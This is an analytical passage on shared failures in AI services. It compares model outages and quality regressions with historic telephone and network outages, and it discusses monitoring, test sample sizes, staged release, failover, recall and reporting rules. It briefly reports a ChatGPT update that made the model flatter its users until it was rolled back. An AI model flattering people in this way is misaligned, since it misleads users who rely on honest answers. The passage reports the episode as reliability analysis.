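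*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. One alarm it describes goes off when more than 4% of a service's requests fail over an hour. Such alarms suit most of the serious incidents in the study, since 49.8% were performance problems and 35.7% were failed deployments. The other 14.5% involved bad output from the model, and users often reported those incidents.

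People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI monitors also gave more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%). Part of the gap is probably because the AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service.

A provider can see a shared fault much sooner than its customers can. Suppose a fault makes 1% of requests fail. A customer who sends 200 requests an hour gets two extra failures, which could easily be chance and would not set off an alarm set at 4%. A provider handling a million requests an hour gets 10,000 extra failures.

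An alarm also helps only if someone responds to it. In September 1991, an AT&T switching centre in Manhattan switched to its own power supply at 10 a.m., but the generators did not start, so a battery took over. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, the operators noticed neither the audible alarms nor the messages on their console. They discovered the problem at 4:30 p.m., when the battery was nearly empty, and could not fix it in time.

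### Why an answer has no checksum

Checksums would have caught the altered bits on the ARPANET and in S3 if the operators had applied them in the right places. In AI services, they can confirm that the weights on a server match the developer's copy. They cannot show whether an answer is right, because there is no correct original to compare it with.

Operators also cannot rely on checking that two servers give identical answers, because the same model can answer the same question differently even with random word choice turned off. Computers round numbers in their calculations, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server handles together. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small Llama model through 25,282 test questions twice with identical settings. On 1.3% of the questions, the mark changed from right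 to wrong or wrong to right. Changes of hardware or serving software that should have made no difference altered up to 2.8% of the marks.

A program can check some content against rules, such as whether code runs, a column of figures adds up, or an English answer contains no Thai characters. A check like the last one could have caught some of the damage to Claude's answers in 2025, but not the answers that were merely worse than usual. Ghanem argues that fixed tools and formal proofs can independently check for the kinds of fault they cover. These methods do not help if the instructions were wrong.

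### How many test questions it takes

Developers commonly ask a model a set of questions with known answers before and after a change and compare the scores. The number of questions they need depends on how small a drop they want to detect. If each version answers a separate random set of questions, the number for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new accuracy. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a fall from 90% to 88%:

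1. The variances of a single answer are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, which add up to 0.1956.
2. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.02² = 0.0004, gives 489.
3. Multiplying by 2.8² = 7.84 gives about 3,800 answers per version.

Suppose a fault affects only one request in a hundred but always produces a wrong answer. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.1%, and the test needs about 18,100 answers per version. If the fault were ten times rarer, the test would need roughly a hundred times as many answers, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the drop in accuracy.

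Kübler and colleagues recommend giving both versions the same questions and comparing the marks one by one. Questions on which both versions are right, or both wrong, then drop out of the calculation. If the new version is no worse, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either version. The formula becomes approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / (p₁ − p₂)²

where f is the share of questions on which the marks differ. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of marks change harmlessly, in line with their reruns, and that the fault adds its own changes to these.

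| Fault | Accuracy before and after | Separate questions, per version | Same questions for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model gets slightly worse | 90% to 88% | 3,800 | 800 |
| One request in 100 always fails | 90% to 89.1% | 18,100 | 2,800 |
| One request in 1,000 always fails | 90% to 89.91% | 1,750,000 | 200,000 |

Kübler and colleagues used this method to detect a drop of only 0.3 percentage points in a larger Llama model. They also found what looked like a defect in the serving software. A compressed version of that model scored 17.7% instead of 57.2%, but the same compressed weights did much better in a different program.

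A test can be smaller if its questions are well chosen. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on an exam of about 12,000 questions and removed the questions whose mark never changed. This cut the exam nearly in half but kept more than 85% of the questions that revealed differences between versions.

The average score is also a poor measure when a fault affects only one kind of request. If a model starts misreading every payslip in a certain format, ten payslips in that format will reveal the fault, while thousands of general questions may not. But it is hard to know which format to test. Anthropic had this problem with its instruction to keep answers short, which passed weeks of tests before a broader set of questions showed a drop in scores.

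### Cheap tests that only look for change

A customer can check whether a model has changed without using questions that have right answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends the same prompts to a model every few hours, 800 short requests in all. It converts the replies into lists of numbers and measures how far the new replies are from the original set. It then shuffles the two sets together many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

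In trials, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal in the probabilities that some providers return for a model's most likely next words. They sent the single letter "x" every hour and watched for shifts in these probabilities. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, this would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for hourly exam questions.

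Researchers followed 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. They could not tell what had changed. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

Many providers do not return probabilities, so the same group developed a test that needs only the model's output words. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. Even a tiny change in the model can then make one of those words stop appearing. Over 23 days, 8 of the 53 services they monitored changed in this way. One provider's public log confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

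These tests are good at detecting changes that affect every request, but can easily miss a fault that affects only a few. The word test sends 15 requests a day. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, the chance that at least one of the 15 would be misrouted was about 11%. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the chance would have been 93%.

A test for change also cannot find an error that has been in the weights since release, because the model does not change when a customer first sends the input that triggers the error. The test cannot distinguish harm from improvement either, since a repair would set it off as readily as a fault.

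### What users, reviewers and other models can catch

Rosen describes how, in 1980, a flood of telephone calls to the control centre gave the first sign that the ARPANET's trouble was national. Users' reports were just as important when Claude Code got worse in 2026. Anthropic says it was able to make the repairs because users sent feedback or posted specific, repeatable examples. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers have.

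User complaints can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but only if people recognise a bad answer. Many ChatGPT users liked its flattery, which made them poor judges of it, and someone who asks for a medical or legal explanation may be unable to check it.

Trained reviewers can instead read a random sample of answers. BBN's engineers did something similar when they examined the memory of a few ARPANET switches, which was enough because nearly every switch was full of the same three updates. With AI models the sample has to be larger. If a fault affects one answer in a hundred, a reviewer who reads 300 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. One example is enough if the fault leaves something as odd as a stray Thai character. If the fault only makes answers slightly worse, one example looks like an ordinary mistake, and the reviewers need samples as large as those for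 test questions.

Privacy rules may limit what reviewers can read, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. Ghanem adds that a person who sees a machine's assessment before forming a view is no longer an independent check. Reviewers should therefore judge an answer before they see how an automated grader marked it.

A second model can read far more than people can. A company could send a copy of its requests to another developer's model and record how often the two disagree, without anyone having to know the right answers. Suppose they normally disagree on 15% of requests, and a fault then makes the main model wrong on one request in a hundred. If the second model disagrees with all those wrong answers, the disagreement rate rises to 15.85%. Detecting this rise reliably takes about 28,000 requests before the fault and as many after it, which a large service may handle within minutes.

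This method finds only errors that the two models do not share. Models used as judges also tend to favour models like themselves. Ghanem's measure of this problem is a ratio:

ρ = (share of the first model's own errors that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted errors that it misses)

ρ is the share of the first model's errors that a checker misses, divided by the share of planted errors it misses. If the checker misses 50% of the first model's errors but only 20% of planted ones, ρ is 2.5, and a developer who tested it only on planted errors would greatly underestimate how many of the first model's errors it misses. A ρ of 1 means the checker and the first model fail independently, and a ρ below 1 means the checker is better at finding the first model's errors than planted ones.

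Models can also look for faults in the software around a model. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code change that had made Claude Code forget its reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one case, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug. But the result suggests that it may be worth rechecking old code whenever a better model appears.

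### When a false alarm sets off the reaction

Rosen proposed switches that would take themselves out of service, assuming an alarm that never gave false warnings. Statistical tests of AI models cannot meet that condition. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run once a day, gives about 18 false alarms a year, so if a real fault appears once a year, nearly all the alarms are false.

A false alarm is a nuisance if an engineer investigates it, but dangerous if a program responds by moving all the work to another provider. If thousands of companies bought the same monitoring tool, a harmless hardware change at one provider could set off all their alarms at once, and the sudden shift of work could overload the other provider. The ARPANET's line tests had a similar effect in 1980, when they closed working lines between overloaded switches.

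A stricter test, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, would raise about one false alarm every three years instead of 18 a year. But it would need about 8,300 answers per version instead of 3,800 to detect the same fall from 90% to 88%. Leshin and colleagues' monitor instead adds up evidence over successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold, which may delay the warning when the change is small.

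An operator can also match the reaction to the quality of the evidence. Crashed servers are easy to confirm, so software can safely stop sending them work as long as enough healthy ones remain. A small drop in a test score is a better reason to pause a release or call an engineer than to move every customer.

### What telephone companies had to report

The local telephone outages of June 1991 showed that a single company may not be able to tell that others have the same fault. The power failure in Manhattan that September stranded two members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) at New York airports and added to the pressure for new rules.

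From 6 April 1992, the FCC required telephone companies to report any outage of at least 30 minutes that might affect more than 50,000 customers. The FCC soon lowered the threshold to 30,000 and added outages that affected airports, emergency calls and nuclear power plants, according to its *Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team Technical Paper* (1996). The final reports had to explain the root cause, and an industry committee passed them on almost immediately so that other companies could look for the same fault in their own networks.

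The reports also let researchers study failures as a group. *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (Kuhn, 1997) analysed two years of them, from April 1992 to March 1994. It measured downtime in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes.

| Cause | Share of outages | Share of downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Human error, by telephone staff and others | 49% | 28% |
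| Hardware | 19% | 7% |
| Software | 14% | 2% |
| Acts of nature | 11% | 18% |
| Overload | 6% | 44% |
| Vandalism | 1% | 1% |

Kuhn concluded that software was not the network's weak point. He credited the network's reliability partly to switches that could reroute calls and partly to operators who could step in quickly. His figure for overload is probably too high, because the reports counted everyone served by an overloaded switch, including people who were not trying to call.

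The share of downtime attributed to software depends on what counts as a software fault. Kuhn counted mismatched versions, botched upgrades and wrong data as human error. Together these caused about 7% of the downtime, more than three times as much as errors in the programs themselves. Several of the AI faults of 2025 and 2026 also began with a change staff made, so a similar classification could make AI software look more reliable than users find it to be.

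The two years Kuhn studied also included no crash like AT&T's in 1990. That crash probably affected 21.7 million customers for nine hours, or about 11.7 billion customer-minutes. All the software failures in Kuhn's two years add up to 0.36 billion customer-minutes, and outages of every kind add up to 17 billion. We can therefore learn little from a few quiet years about the risk of a rare, shared failure.

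Kuhn's data does match the 1990 crash in one respect, since 31 of the 44 software failures happened while the system was recovering from something else.

Even compulsory reports could give a confused picture of a shared fault. A message on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (1998) describes a failure at Illuminet, which supplied signalling to many telephone companies. Some of its customers filed reports, some withdrew theirs, and others filed none. Illuminet itself did not appear in the list of reports. In 2004 the FCC adopted reporting rules that covered signalling suppliers as well as wireless, cable and satellite companies.

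### Would today's rules reveal a shared AI fault?

No AI rule works quite like the FCC's. Three laws in force in 2026 come closest.

| Law | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
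| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major technology incidents, including those that start at a supplier | Four hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |

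The AI Act also requires reporting on high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems.

Whether an incident must be reported under the AI Act and SB 53 depends mostly on how much harm it did, whereas the FCC's test was how many customers lost service and for how long. The outages of 3 September 2026 would easily have passed a threshold of 30 minutes and 30,000 customers, but they probably did not have to be reported under either AI law unless they led to serious harm. The same is probably true of the weeks when Claude gave some users worse answers.

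DORA is more likely to reveal a shared outage. If several banks reported trouble on the same morning and named the same supplier, a regulator could see the connection. But DORA applies only to finance, and each bank must first decide that its own incident is major. Suppose ten lenders use one model that misreads a few payslips a day. Each lender's problem would be minor, so perhaps none would report it, even though together they could have wrongly refused loans to thousands of people.

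For other industries, the best records are those that researchers compile themselves. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu checked the outages at model developers against the companies' status pages or published explanations. Such a list includes only failures that somebody noticed and published, so it is likely to miss many subtle declines in quality. *Latest outage analysis from the telephone companies* (Donelan, 1998) gives the same warning about the FCC's reports, which left out any failure below the reporting threshold.

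Wu also found a way to see who depends on AI services without asking them. On the Ethereum blockchain, traders publish the automated programs they use, and every trade is public. On days with an eight-hour AI outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell by about a third, while the programs already running traded as usual. The traders evidently needed AI to write their software but not to run it. Reporting rules would not have revealed this dependence, because the traders had no outages of their own to report.

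## Which ways of containing a shared fault work for AI models?

Most of the methods that contain outages in telephone and data networks also work for AI services, because a provider controls its own machines much as AT&T controlled its switches. They work less well against wrong answers. Moving work to another server helps when a server breaks, but not when the error is in the weights, because the other server runs the same weights. And once customers download a model and run it themselves, nobody can contain a fault in it centrally.

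### Staged release

In a staged release, an operator applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. A staged release would probably have confined CrowdStrike's 2024 crash to a small share of its customers, because computers crashed soon after receiving the faulty file.

A staged release would have helped AT&T much less. The network crashed about a month after the company loaded the faulty software, so a release spread over several days would have finished weeks before anything triggered the fault.

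A simple formula gives the chance that a trial meets a rare trigger. Suppose that with the new software on every switch, a trigger would come once every T days on average. If a share f of the switches runs the software for t days, the chance of at least one trigger is

1 − e^(−*ft*/T)

The table assumes that T is 30 days, a rough guess from AT&T's single wait of about a month.

| Share of switches in the trial | Length of the trial | Chance of meeting the trigger |
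|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 days | 1% |
| 10% | 30 days | 10% |
| 50% | 30 days | 39% |
| 10% | 900 days | 95% |

Even a trial that triggered the defect might have looked harmless. In the epidemic model of the crash, each reset led to an average of about 1.1 more when every switch had the defect and sent one message a second to each of the others. With the new software on only half the switches, the average would have been about 0.56, so the resets would have died out. AT&T's engineers would have seen a switch or two restart. To catch the defect, they would have had to investigate a problem that had apparently gone away on its own.

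Only switches that AT&T had left on the old version would have been safe on 15 January. At that message rate, leaving about one in nine switches on the old version would also have been enough to stop the failures from spreading.

AI services can expose rare faults quickly in a small trial because they handle so many requests. If one request in a million triggers a fault and a service handles 100 million a day, a trial on 1% of the traffic has a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once within three days. But somebody still has to notice the bad answer, and some triggers do not depend on the number of requests.

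One of these caused a large outage at OpenAI. All the company's services slowed or stopped between 3:16 p.m. and 7:38 p.m. Pacific time on 11 December 2024, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). Its engineers had just installed a program to collect measurements from its computers. OpenAI groups these computers into hundreds of clusters and manages them with a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, a set of servers that tracks the other machines and assigns them programs to run.

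Willison (2024), in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the new program made every machine send demanding requests to the control plane, and that the work each request required grew with the size of the cluster. Because the number of requests also grew with cluster size, the total load grew with the square of that size. A cluster of 5,000 machines would have had 2,500 times the load of a cluster of 100. A trial on small clusters could therefore have gone well, and the clusters that lost their control planes were mostly large.

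The damage also took time to appear. According to iximiuz Labs, a training site for engineers, machines had stored copies of the network addresses they needed, so services kept running for a while without the control plane. By the time the services failed, the new program was everywhere. Each stage of a release therefore has to last longer than a fault takes to show. If a release starts at 1% of machines and doubles every ten minutes, and the damage takes an hour to appear, 64% of machines will have the fault before anyone sees it.

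OpenAI promised afterwards to phase in all changes to its infrastructure configuration. It also planned to release bad changes deliberately to test whether its systems would detect and reverse them. These promises concerned infrastructure, but the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, four months later, was a change to the model. OpenAI tested that update in a small trial that measured the wrong thing, then replaced the old version within two days.

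### Rollback and fixed versions

AT&T returned its switches to the previous program the day after the crash, and OpenAI rolled back the flattering model in about 24 hours. Rollback works only if an earlier version is free of the fault. The ARPANET's operators had no fault-free version of their current routing method, because its comparison rule had been wrong from the start. An AI developer is in the same position if a model has had a weakness since its release, and the previous model may well share it.

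Companies that build products on an AI model can often ask for a specific version instead of the newest one, which lets them wait while others encounter a new version's problems. AT&T had no switches still running the old software in January 1990. Such switches would have protected their neighbours as well, because the failures spread from switch to switch, whereas a company that keeps an old AI model protects only itself and its customers.

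It also protects them only partly, because the provider can change the serving software even when the weights stay fixed. The faults that damaged some of Claude's answers in 2025 all came from such changes.

Customers can stay on a fixed version only until the provider retires it to free the chips that run it. The remaining customers then have to move at about the same time, and those who had already moved lose the version they might have gone back to. Suppose 30% of customers stay on an old version until it retires six months after its successor's release. If a defect in the successor first causes failures after one month, as AT&T's did, the 30% keep working, but if it does so after seven months, it stops every customer.

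Providers could reduce this risk by giving groups of customers different retirement dates. They could also keep the old weights in storage, which costs little compared with running them. Restoring a stored model is slower than switching to one that is still running, because engineers must first load it onto enough machines. The newer serving software may also no longer run it properly.

### Separate cells

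A cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own machines, data and configuration, that serves a fixed group of customers. If a bad file or request disables one of ten equal cells, 90% of customers are unaffected. Amazon's S3 had no such boundaries between its servers in 2008, so a few false messages spread to all its data centres.

Separate machines give little protection if one command can change them all. OpenAI's hundreds of clusters might have worked as cells in December 2024, but they failed together because the company had installed the same program in all of them within a short time. Google's cloud regions had a similar weakness in June 2025, when Google's database copied the faulty record to every region.

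Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI were closer to real cells because companies other than Anthropic ran them. The misrouting of 2025 affected Claude customers on those services far less than it affected Anthropic's direct customers.

Cells need more spare capacity than one large pool, which is expensive when the machines contain AI chips. Suppose a service has 1,000 requests in progress on average, and requests arrive independently and at random. The number in progress typically varies by about the square root of 1,000, or 32. To allow for three times this variation, the provider needs room for about 1,095 requests. If it divides the work among ten cells that average 100 requests each, the number in each cell varies by about 10. Each cell then needs room for 130 requests, so the ten together need room for 1,300, which takes about 19% more equipment than the single pool.

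A provider short of chips will be tempted to let busy cells borrow from quiet ones. This saves money on ordinary days but can let an overload spread from one cell to others.

Cells don't protect against an error in the weights if every cell runs the same model. They could run different versions, but then customers would get different answers depending on their cell.

### Limits on load and retries

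AT&T's engineers ended the 1990 crash by reducing the message load before they repaired the software. OpenAI's recovery in 2024 was partly similar. *Analysis of OpenAI's December 2024 Outage*, by DevOps Operations Practice, reports that OpenAI's engineers resized clusters, blocked traffic to the overloaded interface and added capacity.

AI providers also limit load in normal times by capping how many requests and how much text each customer may send per minute. The caps stop one customer from crowding out the rest. They are less useful when all customers stay within their limits but keep retrying failed requests.

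Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and its customers need 90. If attempts rise above 100 a second, the servers waste time on requests whose senders have given up, and they complete only 60 a second. A brief fault has pushed the service into this overloaded state, and each customer's software tries each request up to four times. Let p be the chance that an attempt fails.

1. A request fails for good only if all four attempts fail, which has probability p⁴.
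2. The service completes 60 of the 90 requests, so p⁴ = 30/90, and p is about 0.76.
3. The other 24% of attempts succeed. Since there are 60 successes a second, there must be 60 / 0.24 = 250 attempts.

The load stays at 250 after the original fault has gone, so the overload sustains itself. Without retries, the load would fall to 90 and the service would recover. It would also recover if retries were capped at 10% of each customer's requests, because the total would then be at most 99.

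Programs can also wait before trying again, for a time that is partly random and grows after each failure. Google's Service Control lacked such delays in 2025. Waiting spreads the retries out and gives the servers time to recover. But if every program still makes all its attempts, waiting only postpones some of the load during a long outage, so programs also need a limit on retries.

This method may matter more for AI services than it did for telephone switches. One request from an AI agent can occupy a server for minutes, and that work is wasted if the agent has stopped waiting. Agents also don't give up out of impatience, as telephone callers do.

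### Blocking a source or an input

BBN ended the ARPANET's crash with a patch that made every switch ignore updates from IMP 50. An AI provider can similarly suspend an account whose requests are crashing its servers, or reject every request with a certain format or length. Such blocks work well against a fault in serving software if engineers can describe the trigger exactly.

The trigger for an error in a model's weights is harder to describe, because people can put the same question in countless ways. The provider therefore needs a filter that classifies requests by meaning, and such a filter makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of the requests that trigger the error and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. If one request in 100,000 triggers the error, a million requests contain ten that do. The filter blocks nine of them, along with about 1,000 harmless requests. That may be acceptable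 if the error is dangerous, but not if it is only a wrong total on a payslip.

An imperfect filter can stop a message that spreads between AI agents. If each affected agent passes the message on to 1.5 others on average, a filter that catches 40% of the copies reduces that average to 0.9, and the message eventually dies out. At that rate of spread, any filter that catches more than a third of the copies would be enough.

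Operators can also choose how much to block. Since RFC 7606, internet routers have usually discarded a damaged route and kept the connection open. An AI service can likewise refuse one request without closing the customer's account or restarting the server.

Blocking is also risky, because the provider has to send the new filter to every server, often in a hurry. CrowdStrike's faulty file was also an urgent update to a list of things to look for. Engineers can release a filter in stages, but the original fault continues on servers that haven't received it yet.

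### A control path that does not depend on the failed service

Repairs to the ARPANET took three or four hours because the control centre could reach most switches only through the network that had failed. OpenAI's engineers had the same problem in December 2024, when they needed the control plane to remove the program that was overloading it. iximiuz Labs describes how the overload locked them out.

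OpenAI admitted that it had no way to guarantee its engineers access in these conditions, and promised to build a "break-glass" mechanism that would let them in during an emergency. Such a mechanism might use separate servers that ordinary machines cannot contact, so ordinary traffic cannot overload them. The loader/dumper mode that Rosen wanted overloaded IMPs to enter served a similar purpose.

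This method carries over to AI services almost unchanged, and so does its main drawback. An emergency entrance gives attackers another way in, and because engineers seldom use it, it may be broken when they need it.

AI adds one new way to lose the control path. If a company's engineers rely on an AI agent to diagnose faults and operate the servers, they may lose the agent in the same outage they are trying to end. They need another model that runs elsewhere, or enough practice to do the work themselves.

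Customers also need a control path that works during an outage. A bank, for example, should be able to switch off its AI assistant and send cases to staff without logging in to the provider's website. During Anthropic's outage of 29 September 2026, people who had been signed out could not log back in.

### Failover to another provider

When an AI provider fails, one customer can easily move its work to a competitor, but it may be impossible for all of the provider's customers to move at once.

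Suppose three providers each carry a load of 100 and can carry at most 130. If one fails and its users split evenly between the other two, each of those faces a load of 150. Both are then overloaded, and if they collapse, all three providers are down.

The two remaining providers can prevent this by limiting load. If each accepts 130 and turns away 20, they serve 260 out of 300, or 87%, though some of the people they turn away will be their own regular customers. They could also cope if no more than 60% of the failed provider's users switched, because each would then face at most 130. With five providers of the same size, the four that remained would each face 125 even if all of the failed provider's users switched.

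A company can't discover this problem by testing its own backup plan. If it switches to its backup provider on an ordinary day, it adds almost nothing to that provider's load, so the test succeeds. It could pay the provider to reserve capacity, but it would hardly ever use those chips.

A company can also use both suppliers all the time. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). A company that sends a tenth of its daily work to a second AI model at least knows that the connection works and what the answers look like.

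A backup model may give worse answers because developers adjust a product's prompts, the instructions they give a model, until the usual model follows them well. If a product is right 95% of the time with its usual model and 85% with the backup, switching triples its errors. Wrong answers are harder to notice than an outage, so some users would rather wait an hour for the usual model than risk them.

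The backup may also depend on the same building as the main service. A single outage in Memphis, for instance, may have affected both Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026. CircleID points out that when unrelated failures overlap, companies that rely on switching between a few providers are in much the same position as they would be in a shared failure.

A company can avoid the rush by keeping a downloaded model on its own machines as a backup, because neither other customers' traffic nor a provider's outage can disrupt it.

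### Downloaded models and recall

A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer goes out of business. But if somebody finds a defect in it, the developer cannot replace or switch off other people's copies.

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese downloadable models (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026). They point out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose its origin. They found that use of such models was already widespread in the American economy but often hard to track.

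According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's machines, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. An outage at Alibaba would not stop the assistant, but one at the American provider could. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A developer that has no contract with the companies using its model may not know whom to warn about a fault. CrowdStrike, by contrast, knew its customers and could at least withdraw its faulty file.

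The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions. This comparison probably exaggerates the work for any one company. Replacing a model requires no work on cell towers, and the committees themselves write that replacing copies can take months. Finding all the copies is harder than replacing them.

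The chairmen are mainly worried about Chinese influence and security, but an accidental defect in an American downloadable model would be just as hard to recall. If 10% of the companies still using a faulty model replaced it each month, 28% of the original users would still have it after a year.

The same slowness protects users from a defect in a new version. Each company decides when to update, so a bad release reaches companies over months, much like an unplanned staged release. Companies can also keep an old version as long as they like, since no provider can retire it.

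Smalley lists an "AI bill of materials" among the committees' 12 recommendations. This would presumably record which models a product contains. It would help companies find a defective model in products they had bought, but each company would still have to replace its own copies.

### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have done more than most to deal with shared suppliers. Outside suppliers cause a third of technology failures at European financial firms, according to the first annual report under DORA, the EU law on technology risk in finance (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

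DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report incidents, manage their technology risks and supplier relationships, and test how well they would withstand disruption. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) adds that a firm using AI must consider the developer of the underlying model, even if the firm bought the product from another software company.

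European regulators can also supervise a supplier directly if they designate it as critical. They consider how important the supplier is to the financial system, whether firms use it for essential work and how easily firms could replace it. Regulators can inspect a designated supplier, require information from it and, in some circumstances, fine it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable.

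Britain has a similar system. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a supplier only once the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. The Treasury chose four cloud companies in July 2026 and five other suppliers in November, none of them a specialist AI developer. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, regulators can require designated suppliers to test how they would handle particular disruptions, report incidents in phases and assess their own resilience.

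These powers already cover part of the AI supply chain, because many firms reach AI models through the designated cloud companies. But Wraight notes that British oversight applies only to specific services that are important to the whole financial system, so an AI model sold by a designated company may not be included. The rules also concern whether a service keeps running, and it is less clear what they would require when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers.

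In both systems, financial firms remain responsible for their own dependence on suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) advises British firms to understand which critical suppliers they depend on, test how they would respond to disruption and check that they could leave a supplier. Firms might each do this well and still all choose the same backup. A regulator could add up the demand in their plans and ask the backup provider whether it could handle the total. It has more authority to ask this of suppliers it has designated, which so far do not include the specialist AI developers.

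### Which methods carry over

In this table, "fully" means that a method works as well for AI models as it does for networks, with the same limits.

| Method | Network failure it answers | Against AI outages | Against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Fully | Partly, if somebody notices the errors in time |
| Rollback | AT&T, 1990 | Fully | Partly, because people may already have acted on the answers |
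| Keeping some users on an old version | AT&T, 1990 | Partly, because the serving software still changes | Partly, until the version retires |
| Separate cells | Amazon S3, 2008 | Fully | Not at all, if the error is in weights that all cells share |
| Limits on load and retries | AT&T, 1990 | Fully | Not at all |
| Blocking a source or input | ARPANET, 1980 | Fully, if engineers can describe the trigger exactly | Partly, because people can word a request in many ways |
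| Independent control path | ARPANET, 1980 | Fully | Partly, because it speeds up a repair but does not find the error |
| Failover to another provider | AT&T, 1990 | Partly, because the other providers may overload | Partly, if the other model does not make the same error |
| Central recall of downloaded copies | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Not at all | Not at all |
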